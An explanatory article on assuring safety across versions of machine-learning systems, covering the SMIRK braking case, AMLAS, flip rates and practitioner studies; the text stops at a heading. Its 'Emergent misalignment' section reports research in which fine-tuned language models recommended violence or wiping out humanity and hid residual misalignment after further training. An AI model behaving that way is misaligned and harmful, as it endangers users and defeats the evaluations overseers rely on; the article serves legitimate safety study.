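# Assuring changes between versions of machine-learning systems

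## What is a delta, and why do developers and safety assessors treat it differently?

Machine learning produces software from examples. A developer collects data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's outputs fit the data. The trained model can then process new inputs. Developers now use such models where a failure can injure or kill people, such as in emergency braking in cars, obstacle detection on ships and diagnosis from medical scans. Before a system is used in such a role, someone has to establish justified confidence that it is acceptably safe in its intended use, which engineers call safety assurance.

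Developers often retrain learned models on fresh data, correct labels, adjust settings and move the models to cheaper chips. After each such change, the existing evidence describes a slightly different system from the one in use. A delta is the difference in data, weights, code or settings between two successive versions of a system, together with the resulting change in behaviour. A good version log lists everything a developer altered, but the effect on behaviour only shows up in tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

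### What can change

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system from a Swedish research project, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its design, its test results and a complete safety argument for its machine-learned component. The developers also released the code and 185 GB of images. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

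When a radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the current camera image to a detector. This is a neural network of the widely used YOLO family, and it draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, measures how much that part of the image differs from the training images, and the software discards the detection if the difference is too large. If a remaining detection also passes a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

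A developer could alter any of these parts:

| Part | What it is in SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Training data | Simulated images of three adult figures, with a cylinder as an example of something that is not a pedestrian |
| Labels | A box around each pedestrian, at most 10% larger than the tightest box that fits |
| Weights | About 7.5 million numbers in the detector, set in ten passes over the training data |
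| Architecture | YOLOv5s, which the team chose from several variants for its balance of speed and accuracy |
| Thresholds | The confidence (0.448) above which the detector reports a pedestrian, and the error (0.004) above which the anomaly detector rejects an image |
| Surrounding code | The cropping of the image for the anomaly detector, and the rule that an object once rejected stays rejected |
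| Hardware | The camera, the radar, and a computer that must process at least ten images a second |

Hardware belongs on the list because moving a model to a new computer can change it even if nobody retrains it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe an object detector built with the software library TensorFlow and then moved to a small onboard computer that needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the weights at lower precision, so the model may perform worse in the vehicle than on the test bench. The developer therefore has to repeat the verification tests on the onboard computer.

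The world can also change while the system stays the same. Every safety claim covers a stated set of conditions, called the operational domain. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a car doing at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives, or in what the right outputs are. Camera lenses wear, new kinds of vehicle appear, and situations that were rare in the training data become common. The last of these can cause more errors, because training tends to trade errors on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Drift is not strictly a delta, since there is only one version of the system, but it weakens the same evidence and is often the reason for the next retraining.

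Approving a model once and never changing it would be unsafe for many systems, according to *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a chapter in a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The chapter's reason is that cars and many other machines work in an open world, where they will meet things that were not in the training data. Such systems need an "outer loop" in which engineers find these novelties, collect data on them and retrain the model.

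### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards for nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions.

In SMIRK, the tree starts from a single requirement, that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Two hazards follow from it. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues call this ghost braking and judge it slightly less severe, but the driver can do almost nothing about it.

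Each hazard leads to a requirement on the learned component. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. Lower-level requirements set numerical limits. Within 80 m, the component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and raise no more than one false positive per thousand images. Within 50 m, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.

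Those numbers rest mainly on 208,884 verification images and 38 scripted driving scenarios, 25 of them with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all 25 and never braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there, but it still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios where the person started only 15 or 20 m from the car.

The safety argument depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook. For instance, Borg and colleagues gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, and they accept that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. The argument also assumes that the hazard analysis found the right hazards. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety case holds only where its stated context holds, and their templates include the trained model and its data sets in that context. Retraining the model therefore changes the context of the argument, even if the new model passes every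 test.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Those templates belong to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component while developing the component. The version that Borg and colleagues applied to SMIRK has six stages and produces 34 separate items, including data sets, test logs and pieces of argument.

1. Scoping. Safety engineers work out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component, before anyone settles on a learning technique. The top claim of the case is then that the component satisfies those requirements in the defined environment.
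2. Requirements. The team turns these into quantities that it can measure on a model. In the York group's own example, a stop-sign detector must find signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, invent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each within 1.2 m of its true position. The team folds all three into one average-precision score of at least 0.90, and the score has to hold up across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
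3. Data. The team writes down what the data must be like (relevant, complete, balanced, accurate) and gathers three separate sets, for development, internal testing and verification. SMIRK's makers kept the simulated people apart, so that no figure appears in more than one set.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, log the reasons for each design decision and select a model on the internal test data. Chance enters into training, so every run gives a different model, and several may satisfy the requirements.
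5. Verification. People who took no part in development test the chosen model on data that had no influence on its training. For SMIRK, engineers from a separate company in the consortium did this.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the full system, checks its assumptions about hardware, software and inputs, tests the whole, and sets up monitoring.

The stages are iterative, so a failed verification may send the team back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. The York group also states that the sixth stage applies to every later update as well as to the first release. But its paper gives no rule for how much of the first five stages a team must repeat for a retrained model, and it leaves continuous assurance over a system's life to future work.

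### Two ways of working

AMLAS grew out of safety engineering, which usually represents a project with the V-model. The left arm of the V runs down through requirements and design to implementation at the bottom. The right arm rises through verification (did the engineers build the system correctly?) and validation (did they build the right system?). A team separate from the designers does the checking. In regulated fields, the project ends with certification, for which the certifier examines one particular version.

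Most machine-learning teams use a different process, called MLOps (machine-learning operations). An automated pipeline takes in data, then trains, tests, deploys and monitors a model. When monitoring shows drift or a loss of performance, the pipeline trains a new one. A new version is routine in MLOps, whereas in the V-model it is closer to a new project. *AssuranceOps*, a position piece by the Norwegian ship-classification and certification company DNV, credits MLOps with reproducible training, trial releases to a few users first, and the ability to roll back a bad version.

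The SMIRK team recorded that its system detected only about 76% of children beyond 80 m, which is outside the range the system's requirements cover. Suppose the team wants to fix this weakness. The obvious remedy is to add images of children to the training data and retrain.

In the MLOps loop, this change enters the pipeline as new data. The pipeline retrains the detector, compares the new model with the old one on held-out images, and releases the new model if it scores higher, without requiring anyone to review the safety case.

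On the V the same change enters higher up than one might expect. Retraining looks like building, which belongs at the bottom. But a learned component has no written functional specification, and the National Academies point out that its training examples take the place of one. New examples are in effect a new specification, so the change begins at the top of the left arm and has to go all the way round. Practical difficulties turn up quickly:

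- The simulated figures in SMIRK's data include just one child, whom the team had reserved for verification. Once that child is in the training data, the verifiers need another.
- The confidence threshold of 0.448 came from the old model's results, so somebody has to set it afresh.
- The anomaly detector takes its standard of normality from the same training images as the detector. Unless the team retrains it too, it may throw out the very children that the new detector has begun to find.

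The developer, then, wants to know whether the new version scores better than the old one, and the assessor wants to know whether every claim in the case still has evidence under it. These can receive opposite answers from the same figures. Borg and colleagues tested the detector on its own and then with the anomaly detector behind it, which amounts to a delta with measurements on both sides. The figures for verification images are these:

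| | Detector alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| F1 score, within 80 m | 0.998 | 0.990 | none |

F1 is a standard score that combines false positives and misses. A pipeline that kept whichever version had the higher F1 on these images would have dropped the anomaly detector. But without it, SMIRK exceeds its limit on false positives and the safety case fails.

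The assessor also has reason to be uneasy. The anomaly detector caused only 20 extra misses within 50 m on the internal test images but 2,762 on the verification images, and 2,546 of those involved a single figure, a male road worker. (A test case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip.) The average miss rate stayed well below the 7% limit. But if the three pedestrian figures in the verification set appear about equally often at that range, as the scripted scenarios imply, the miss rate for the road worker alone is above the limit, at 8 or 9%. Borg and colleagues separately checked children, whom they took to be the hardest group, and found the limits satisfied, but they published no such check for the road worker.

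The paper is inconsistent about another requirement, which says that in 99% of five-image sequences SMIRK must miss a pedestrian no more than once. At most 1% of sequences may therefore have two or more misses. The anomaly detector raised that share from 0.13% to 2.3%, which exceeds the limit, but Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because their results apply a limit of 3%. These problems don't make SMIRK a bad piece of work. An outsider can find them only because its makers published so much, and the problems arose even in a system with one pedestrian, one road and permanent good weather.

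### What neither side has

The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025), another chapter of the same report, concludes that putting learned components safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline". Machine-learning researchers would have to think about whole systems, and safety engineers would have to account for what is distinctive about learned components. The academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate such components after development.

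They also call for new methods of managing changes to training data, model parameters, system configuration or the deployment environment, and warn that "small changes can have very large effects on system behavior". They support that warning only by citing a 2023 magazine article on self-driving cars, but SMIRK's road worker is a modest example of such an effect.

DNV comes at the gap from the MLOps side. A team may have automated tests, drift monitors and rollback all in good order, and still, in DNV's account, be unable to answer five questions that matter when the stakes are high:

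- What exactly does the developer claim about safety, security and compliance?
- What are the risks, and what reduces them?
- What does each claim rest on, and does that evidence still hold once the team has refreshed the data or updated the model?
- After a given change, what must the team verify again, and what can it carry over from the old version?
- How certain is anyone that the system is safe?

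The third and fourth questions are about deltas. DNV's example is a ship that navigates by camera. A pipeline can report that the vision model's accuracy held steady after retraining. But somebody has to defend the claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog, which depends on the navigation system as well as the vision model.

DNV's proposal, AssuranceOps, connects the safety case to the pipeline so that every system change, detected problem or new piece of evidence prompts a review of the claims it affects. This seems sensible, but DNV is promoting its own recommended practice, reports no trial of the idea and offers no test for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update. DNV also says teams can avoid costly re-certification by limiting new work to the affected modules. That depends on the effects of a change staying inside the module where the developer made it. In SMIRK,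 a retrained detector would also require a new threshold, another review of the anomaly detector and a new child for the verification set.

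## Why can a small change to a model alter its behaviour anywhere?

Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary software affects only a limited part of it. If a programmer corrects the function that converts a ship's speed from knots to metres per second, standard tools can list every function that calls it, directly or through others, and all the data it writes. Code outside that list should behave as before, so the team can concentrate its new tests on the listed code. The method can miss some effects, because a patch can also alter timing or corrupt memory that other code uses, but it gives an assessor a reasoned basis for deciding how much to check.

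Nobody can list which behaviours a change to a neural network will affect. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) point out that a network does not divide into functions with separate jobs, so engineers cannot test it piece by piece as they do conventional software. Almost every input passes through the same weights, so when training changes those weights, it can change the output for almost any input.

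### What one training step does

An invented pedestrian detector has only two weights. It measures how upright an object is and how large it is, multiplies each measurement by its own weight, and adds the results to get a score. If the score reaches 0.5, it reports a pedestrian. Both weights start at 0.4, and the detector misses a child who measures 1.0 for uprightness and 0.2 for size. The developer takes one training step on the child's image, which raises each weight by 0.1 times the corresponding measurement, to 0.50 and 0.42.

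| Object | Upright | Size | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.584 |
| Bollard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.534 |

The detector now finds the child, but it also reports the bollard as a pedestrian, even though the developer did not train it on any bollards. The bollard's score rose by 0.1 × (1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.094. The more the bollard's measurements resemble the child's, the more its score changes.

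Roughly the same relation holds in a real network if the step is small. Let f(x) be the output for an input x, and let the gradient ∇f(x) list how strongly that output responds to each weight. A step of size ε that raises f(x) changes the output for any other input x′ by about

ε ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is zero only if the products cancel out, and developers cannot count on that over thousands of steps for every input that matters. They would not want it either, because the overlap between the lists also lets a model trained on some pedestrians find others.

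### Entanglement

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google use the term entanglement for the problem that "changing anything changes everything". If an engineer recalibrates one sensor in a model with a hundred input signals, the next training run may give the other ninety-nine different weights, because their usefulness depended on what the first already supplied. They say the same of changes to learning settings and the selection of training data. They argue from experience with large systems and do not measure how often or how far a change spreads.

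Models can be entangled with the instructions around them, so whether a new model improves a system can depend on instructions that haven't changed. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had large language models grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. They kept two sets of instructions fixed and changed only the model. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one test collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under the first set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under the second.

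### Random seeds and underspecification

Retraining can change a model even if the data, code and settings stay the same. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the photographs.

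In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues attribute such results to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The seed then determines which of these models the developer gets. The researchers retrained models for several tasks, changing only the seed. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differed more on stress tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

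This matters when assessing a change between versions because the old version may have performed well in unusual conditions partly by luck. If a detector happened to work well in fog despite having little fog in its training data, a retrained detector with the same average score may not.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model can also lose an ability when its developer trains it on something else. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a digit and then to add two. It lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because each training step reduces the error on the current examples, and the calculation doesn't include any increase in error on examples that are no longer in the training data.

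Keeping the old examples in the training data, the usual precaution, helps with forgetting but does not make the new version agree with the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a team that starts again from the original pretrained model and trains it on the old and new data together. The new model is more accurate overall than the deployed one, but it gets many cases wrong that the deployed one got right.

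*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that disagree about how well forgetting can be predicted from how far an update has moved the model's output probabilities. One found this distance a strong and consistent predictor, while the other found its value limited.

### Counting what an update breaks

Yan and colleagues measure the damage by the negative flip rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. Suppose a team tests an update on 10,000 cases. The old model is right on 9,500 of them and the new one on 9,550, and the cases divide as follows:

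| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,320 | 180 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 230 | 270 | 500 |
| Total | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 180 / 10,000, or 1.8%.

To find out whether the gain in accuracy could be luck, the team can use McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same cases. The test sets aside the 9,590 cases on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the models were equally good, the remaining 410 should split about evenly. The test statistic measures how uneven the split is:

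(230 − 180)² / (230 + 180) = 2,500 / 410 ≈ 6.1

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 6.1 or more would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The team can therefore report a statistically significant improvement even though the new model fails on 180 cases that the old one handled.

Average accuracy does not show this because it changes only by the difference between gains and losses. Fifty gains and no losses, or 500 gains and 450 losses, would have produced the same two accuracy figures. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the testing part of verification as computing the model's error on unseen data and comparing it with the required limit. This test has the same weakness, since both models in the example would pass a limit of 6%.

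For a safety case, which cases flipped matters more than how many. The 180 may be tolerable if they have nothing in common, but if they all show road workers, the update has introduced a hazard. SMIRK's anomaly detector introduced a similar hazard when most of its extra misses involved one figure.

Published rates are not always comparable because researchers divide by different totals. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 1.9% in the example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flip rate by the new model's error rate. By that measure, the team would have avoided 40% of the new model's errors (180 of 450) by keeping the old model. Yan and colleagues compare the flip rate with the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the example, the expected rate would be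 95% of 4.5%, or about 4.3%. The actual rate is 1.8%, so the two models share many of their errors.

Some damage does not show up in any of these measures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates in which the new model still classifies an input correctly but has lost the old model's resistance to small, deliberate changes to that input. A tester who runs only the original input will see no flip.

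### Measured flip rates

Early measurements showed that flips are common even without a real change to the model. When Yan and colleagues trained one image classifier twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate stayed at about 30%, but 6.44% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, the figure was 7.77%. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still made about 3% of test images flip from right to wrong. Special training methods can lower these rates, but ordinary retraining is not designed to.

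Xie and colleagues found the same in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised data set. In their main comparison of four tasks, changing only the seed gave flip rates between 2.32% and 4.17%. The highest rate was in paraphrase recognition, where accuracy was 86.03% both before and after the change. On a task with only 2,500 training examples, the rate was 11.43%. Moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points, while the flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain.

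Sheng and Lu brought these measurements to newer models. They compared five pairs of successive releases of open language models on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every update lost some correct answers on every benchmark, from 2.6% of them to 55.2%:

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
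| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval, programming | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH, competition mathematics | +23.6 | 1,139 | 228 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

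The higher figures probably overstate the loss of ability. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to answer without working through the problem, and Qwen2.5 was right on only 1,245 of 3,000 questions. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new model would repeat only by chance. All the models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

Yu and colleagues tested much more recent commercial models. Under the simpler of their two sets of instructions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but they report that it got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that version 3.1 had got right. They ran several Gemini models three times to check for random variation in the service, and the overall scores barely changed. That check covers only averages, so some of the changes in individual judgements could still be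 noise.

Successive commercial releases may differ in almost everything, so these rates are weak evidence of the effect of a small change. The seed experiments are better evidence. In them, retraining with no intended change affected roughly 2 to 8% of test cases for most tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

Flip rates count errors on the task a model is meant to do, but a small change can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. In experiments first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out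 humanity. They called this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task had produced harmful behaviour far outside it.

They also fine-tuned control models. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes had this effect. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to produce flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

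The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). In a large replication, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each fine-tuned version completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for harmfulness. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored as significantly more harmful than the version trained on secure code.

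GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it under both random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Three others showed it under only one seed, so the seed determined whether training them on the same data with the same settings produced a misaligned model.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions saved during training. On average, a model had acquired 93% of the coding skill before the misalignment became detectable, and in five of seven cases stopping early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by not overtraining. This conclusion seems too strong, since a saved version counted as safe if its scores were not significantly worse, and a test of this size can miss a small effect.

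Some other kinds of training data may also cause more misalignment than insecure code does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any question on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model misbehaves at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, their measure of the shift is

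(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The shift is the deterioration caused by the update, divided by the largest deterioration possible. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the shift is 0.2.

The average shift across all data sets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its shift may reflect reduced ability. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between the shifts and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent cases only above 200 billion weights. The disagreement is hard to settle because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion weights and trained each combination with a single seed.

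They also found that the standard test, the original eight questions, can miss a side effect of training. After training on insecure code, the eight models together gave essentially no misaligned answers to those questions, but they had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination.

Further training can hide the problem in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The models then did much better on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers at a low rate when a prompt resembled the original insecure-code data.

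*Follow the Gradient* describes research that may explain why training on code can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The research suggests that a general shift towards misbehaviour is a more stable solution for the network than one confined to code, and fits the training data with lower error. If so, training tends to find the broad change because it is easier. This explanation is still disputed, and Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations are hard to compare because they rest on different models and data.

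Another objection is that few developers train only on flawed examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, who consider such narrow data an unrealistic substitute for full training and recommend mixing in ordinary material. A team that adds images of children to SMIRK's existing data is already closer to this mixed training. The experiments therefore show that a narrow update can change distant behaviour, but they don't estimate how often a normal retraining will.

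### When updates stay local

The effects of many updates do not appear to spread. Domingues and colleagues repeated 12 of their 13 fine-tunings with the same questions but good answers instead of bad ones, and the shifts were close to zero. Even with the bad answers, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of misbehaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that its architecture is part of the reason, because their fine-tuning method adjusted the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different parts of a text, in only 16 of its 64 layers. A developer may therefore be able to limit an update's effects by restricting which weights it can change, though one model is weak evidence for this. These results are also averages, which can hide new failures if other failures are repaired.

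Flips are also unevenly spread. Sheng and Lu found that in multiple-choice tests they mostly fell on questions where the old model was already unsure. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about a randomly chosen flipped answer than about a randomly chosen preserved one 74 to 84% of the time, depending on the update. A team could direct extra tests at such borderline cases. In programming tests, the figure ranged from 44 to 70%, where 50% is chance, so for some updates low confidence did not help predict flips.

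In a system with several modules, a change to one may also fail to affect the final output. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied question-answering systems in which a search module finds passages and a language model answers from them. It replaced an old keyword search with each of three newer methods. In 125 to 156 cases per method, the new search's top ten results missed the relevant passages that the old one had ranked in its top ten. Only 15 to 21% of these cases turned a right answer into a wrong one.

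This result makes the change look better contained than it was, because the reader had already answered most of these questions wrongly with the old passages. Across the three methods, it had answered only 79 correctly, and it got 76 of those wrong after the change of search.

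## What do practitioners say they do not yet know?

Developers have to release updates even though they cannot predict which behaviour an update will change. Five studies from 2023 to 2026 report how practitioners say they handle parts of this problem. None directly addresses how much safety evidence remains valid after an update, so this section relies on practitioners' answers to related questions about standards, training data, monitoring and certification.

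### ISO/PAS 8800 in the car industry

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that the organisation can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which relies on engineers being able to trace a vehicle's behaviour back to explicit code. It adds requirements for training data, testing learned components and the safety argument.

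*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* is a master's thesis by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology, in partnership with IBM. They interviewed twelve people in or close to the car industry about the specification. Four were safety engineers, two were AI researchers, and the rest worked in industry research, business development or IT. Half of them had at least 25 years' experience, and most worked in Sweden.

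Some practitioners had read or heard of ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies mostly had no formal process for applying it. The standard is voluntary, and its requirements will probably change in later editions, so a company that complies now may have to do the work again. One industry researcher called this "a chicken and egg thing", since the standard and the industry each depend on the other to mature.

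The interviewees also objected to the order of work the standards expect. Both standards follow the V-model, which puts hazard analysis before coding. One functional safety engineer had worked in places where teams built working software first, left the documentation until the end and saw ISO 26262 as an obstacle. Another said that programmers often finish a function before anyone analyses its hazards, and called this "reprehensible".

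An industry researcher said of updates, "You can't really comply safety case for these thousands of updates," but added that auditors are usually reasonable about this and accept evidence that the team is doing some of the work. The researcher was talking about software releases in general, and safety cases are probably even harder to maintain for retrained models. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also cite a 2022 paper by Munk and Schweizer, according to which updating a safety case for one bug fix can take more than two weeks.

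This evidence is useful but thin. The questions for the first twelve interviews did not mention retraining, and many answers were about ISO 26262 because so few people had used the newer ISO/PAS 8800. The interviewers also credit one quotation to two different participants. In a second round, they showed six new people, five of them safety engineers, diagrams of where AI tools might help with compliance. Those interviews covered five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 but not the one on operation, where updates to cars already on the road would seem to belong.

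### Training data and runtime monitors

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) sorts the answers from ten interviews into 17 challenges. Most of the interviewees develop learned models for cars and telecommunications. Several challenges concern a missing link between what a system must do and what its training data must contain. One interviewee gave the example of a requirement that images contain a road, which does not specify what kind of road. Four said that their companies had no guidelines for selecting data, and people often relied on habit instead.

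A team that cannot trace a requirement to the data will also have difficulty tracing the data back to requirements. When an update changes the data, the team has no record of which requirements the old data was meant to satisfy.

Five interviewees said that existing safety standards gave them little help with learned models. One engineer explained that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, so the complaint may be partly out of date.

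Companies often respond by basing their safety claims on a runtime monitor, separate software that checks the model while it is in use. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an example. A function developer told Heyn and colleagues that this makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both. Another developer complained that a monitor also rejects some correct detections, as SMIRK's did. As with SMIRK, a team that retrains the model may also have to adjust the monitor.

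### Engineers who retrain routinely

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. Two worked on autonomous vehicles and the others on products such as advertising, chatbots and financial services. Their pipelines usually retrained models automatically, but people still controlled the releases. Ten engineers described a staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first. Engineers checked the results at each stage before moving the version to the next.

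*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said they monitored their systems in use. It also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. Both results could be true, since someone who monitors one model may leave several others unmonitored.

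When Naveed and colleagues asked what people considered most important to monitor, only one respondent named model versions and updates. The respondent had to write this in because it was not a listed option, so the low count is weaker evidence of neglect than it would otherwise be.

### Certification experts

Certifiers have a different problem because they must judge a model that somebody else built. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in German-speaking countries about explainable AI. These methods try to show why a model produced a given output, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result most.

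Several experts had used explainability methods to find errors and biases during development. They did not expect the methods to provide assurance that a model is safe, and almost all of them doubted that anyone could measure explainability. Some still wanted explanations to be a small part of the evidence for certification, alongside tests and human inspection.

### Who answered

| Study | People | Safety specialists | People who build or study models |
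|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Heyn and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Naveed and colleagues | 91 | none listed | about 34 |
| Fresz and colleagues | 15 | not reported | not reported |

Only Heyn and colleagues asked both safety specialists and model developers the same questions, and they spoke to only two safety specialists, one of them an academic. Any difference between the two professions' answers could therefore come from the questions, the industry or the individuals.

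Few of the people in these studies clearly run safety-critical models at a large scale. The two engineers from autonomous-vehicle companies come closest, but they were interviewed four or five years ago. The largest sample, a survey of 91 people, is also the least specialised. Education was the respondents' most common field of experience, and more than half had worked with machine learning for three years or less.

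None of the five studies focuses on medicine, railways or aviation. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld warn against applying their findings to aircraft or medical devices, which have different regulations and development processes. Within these limits, the answers point to six decisions that practitioners do not know how to make.

### 1. When to retrain

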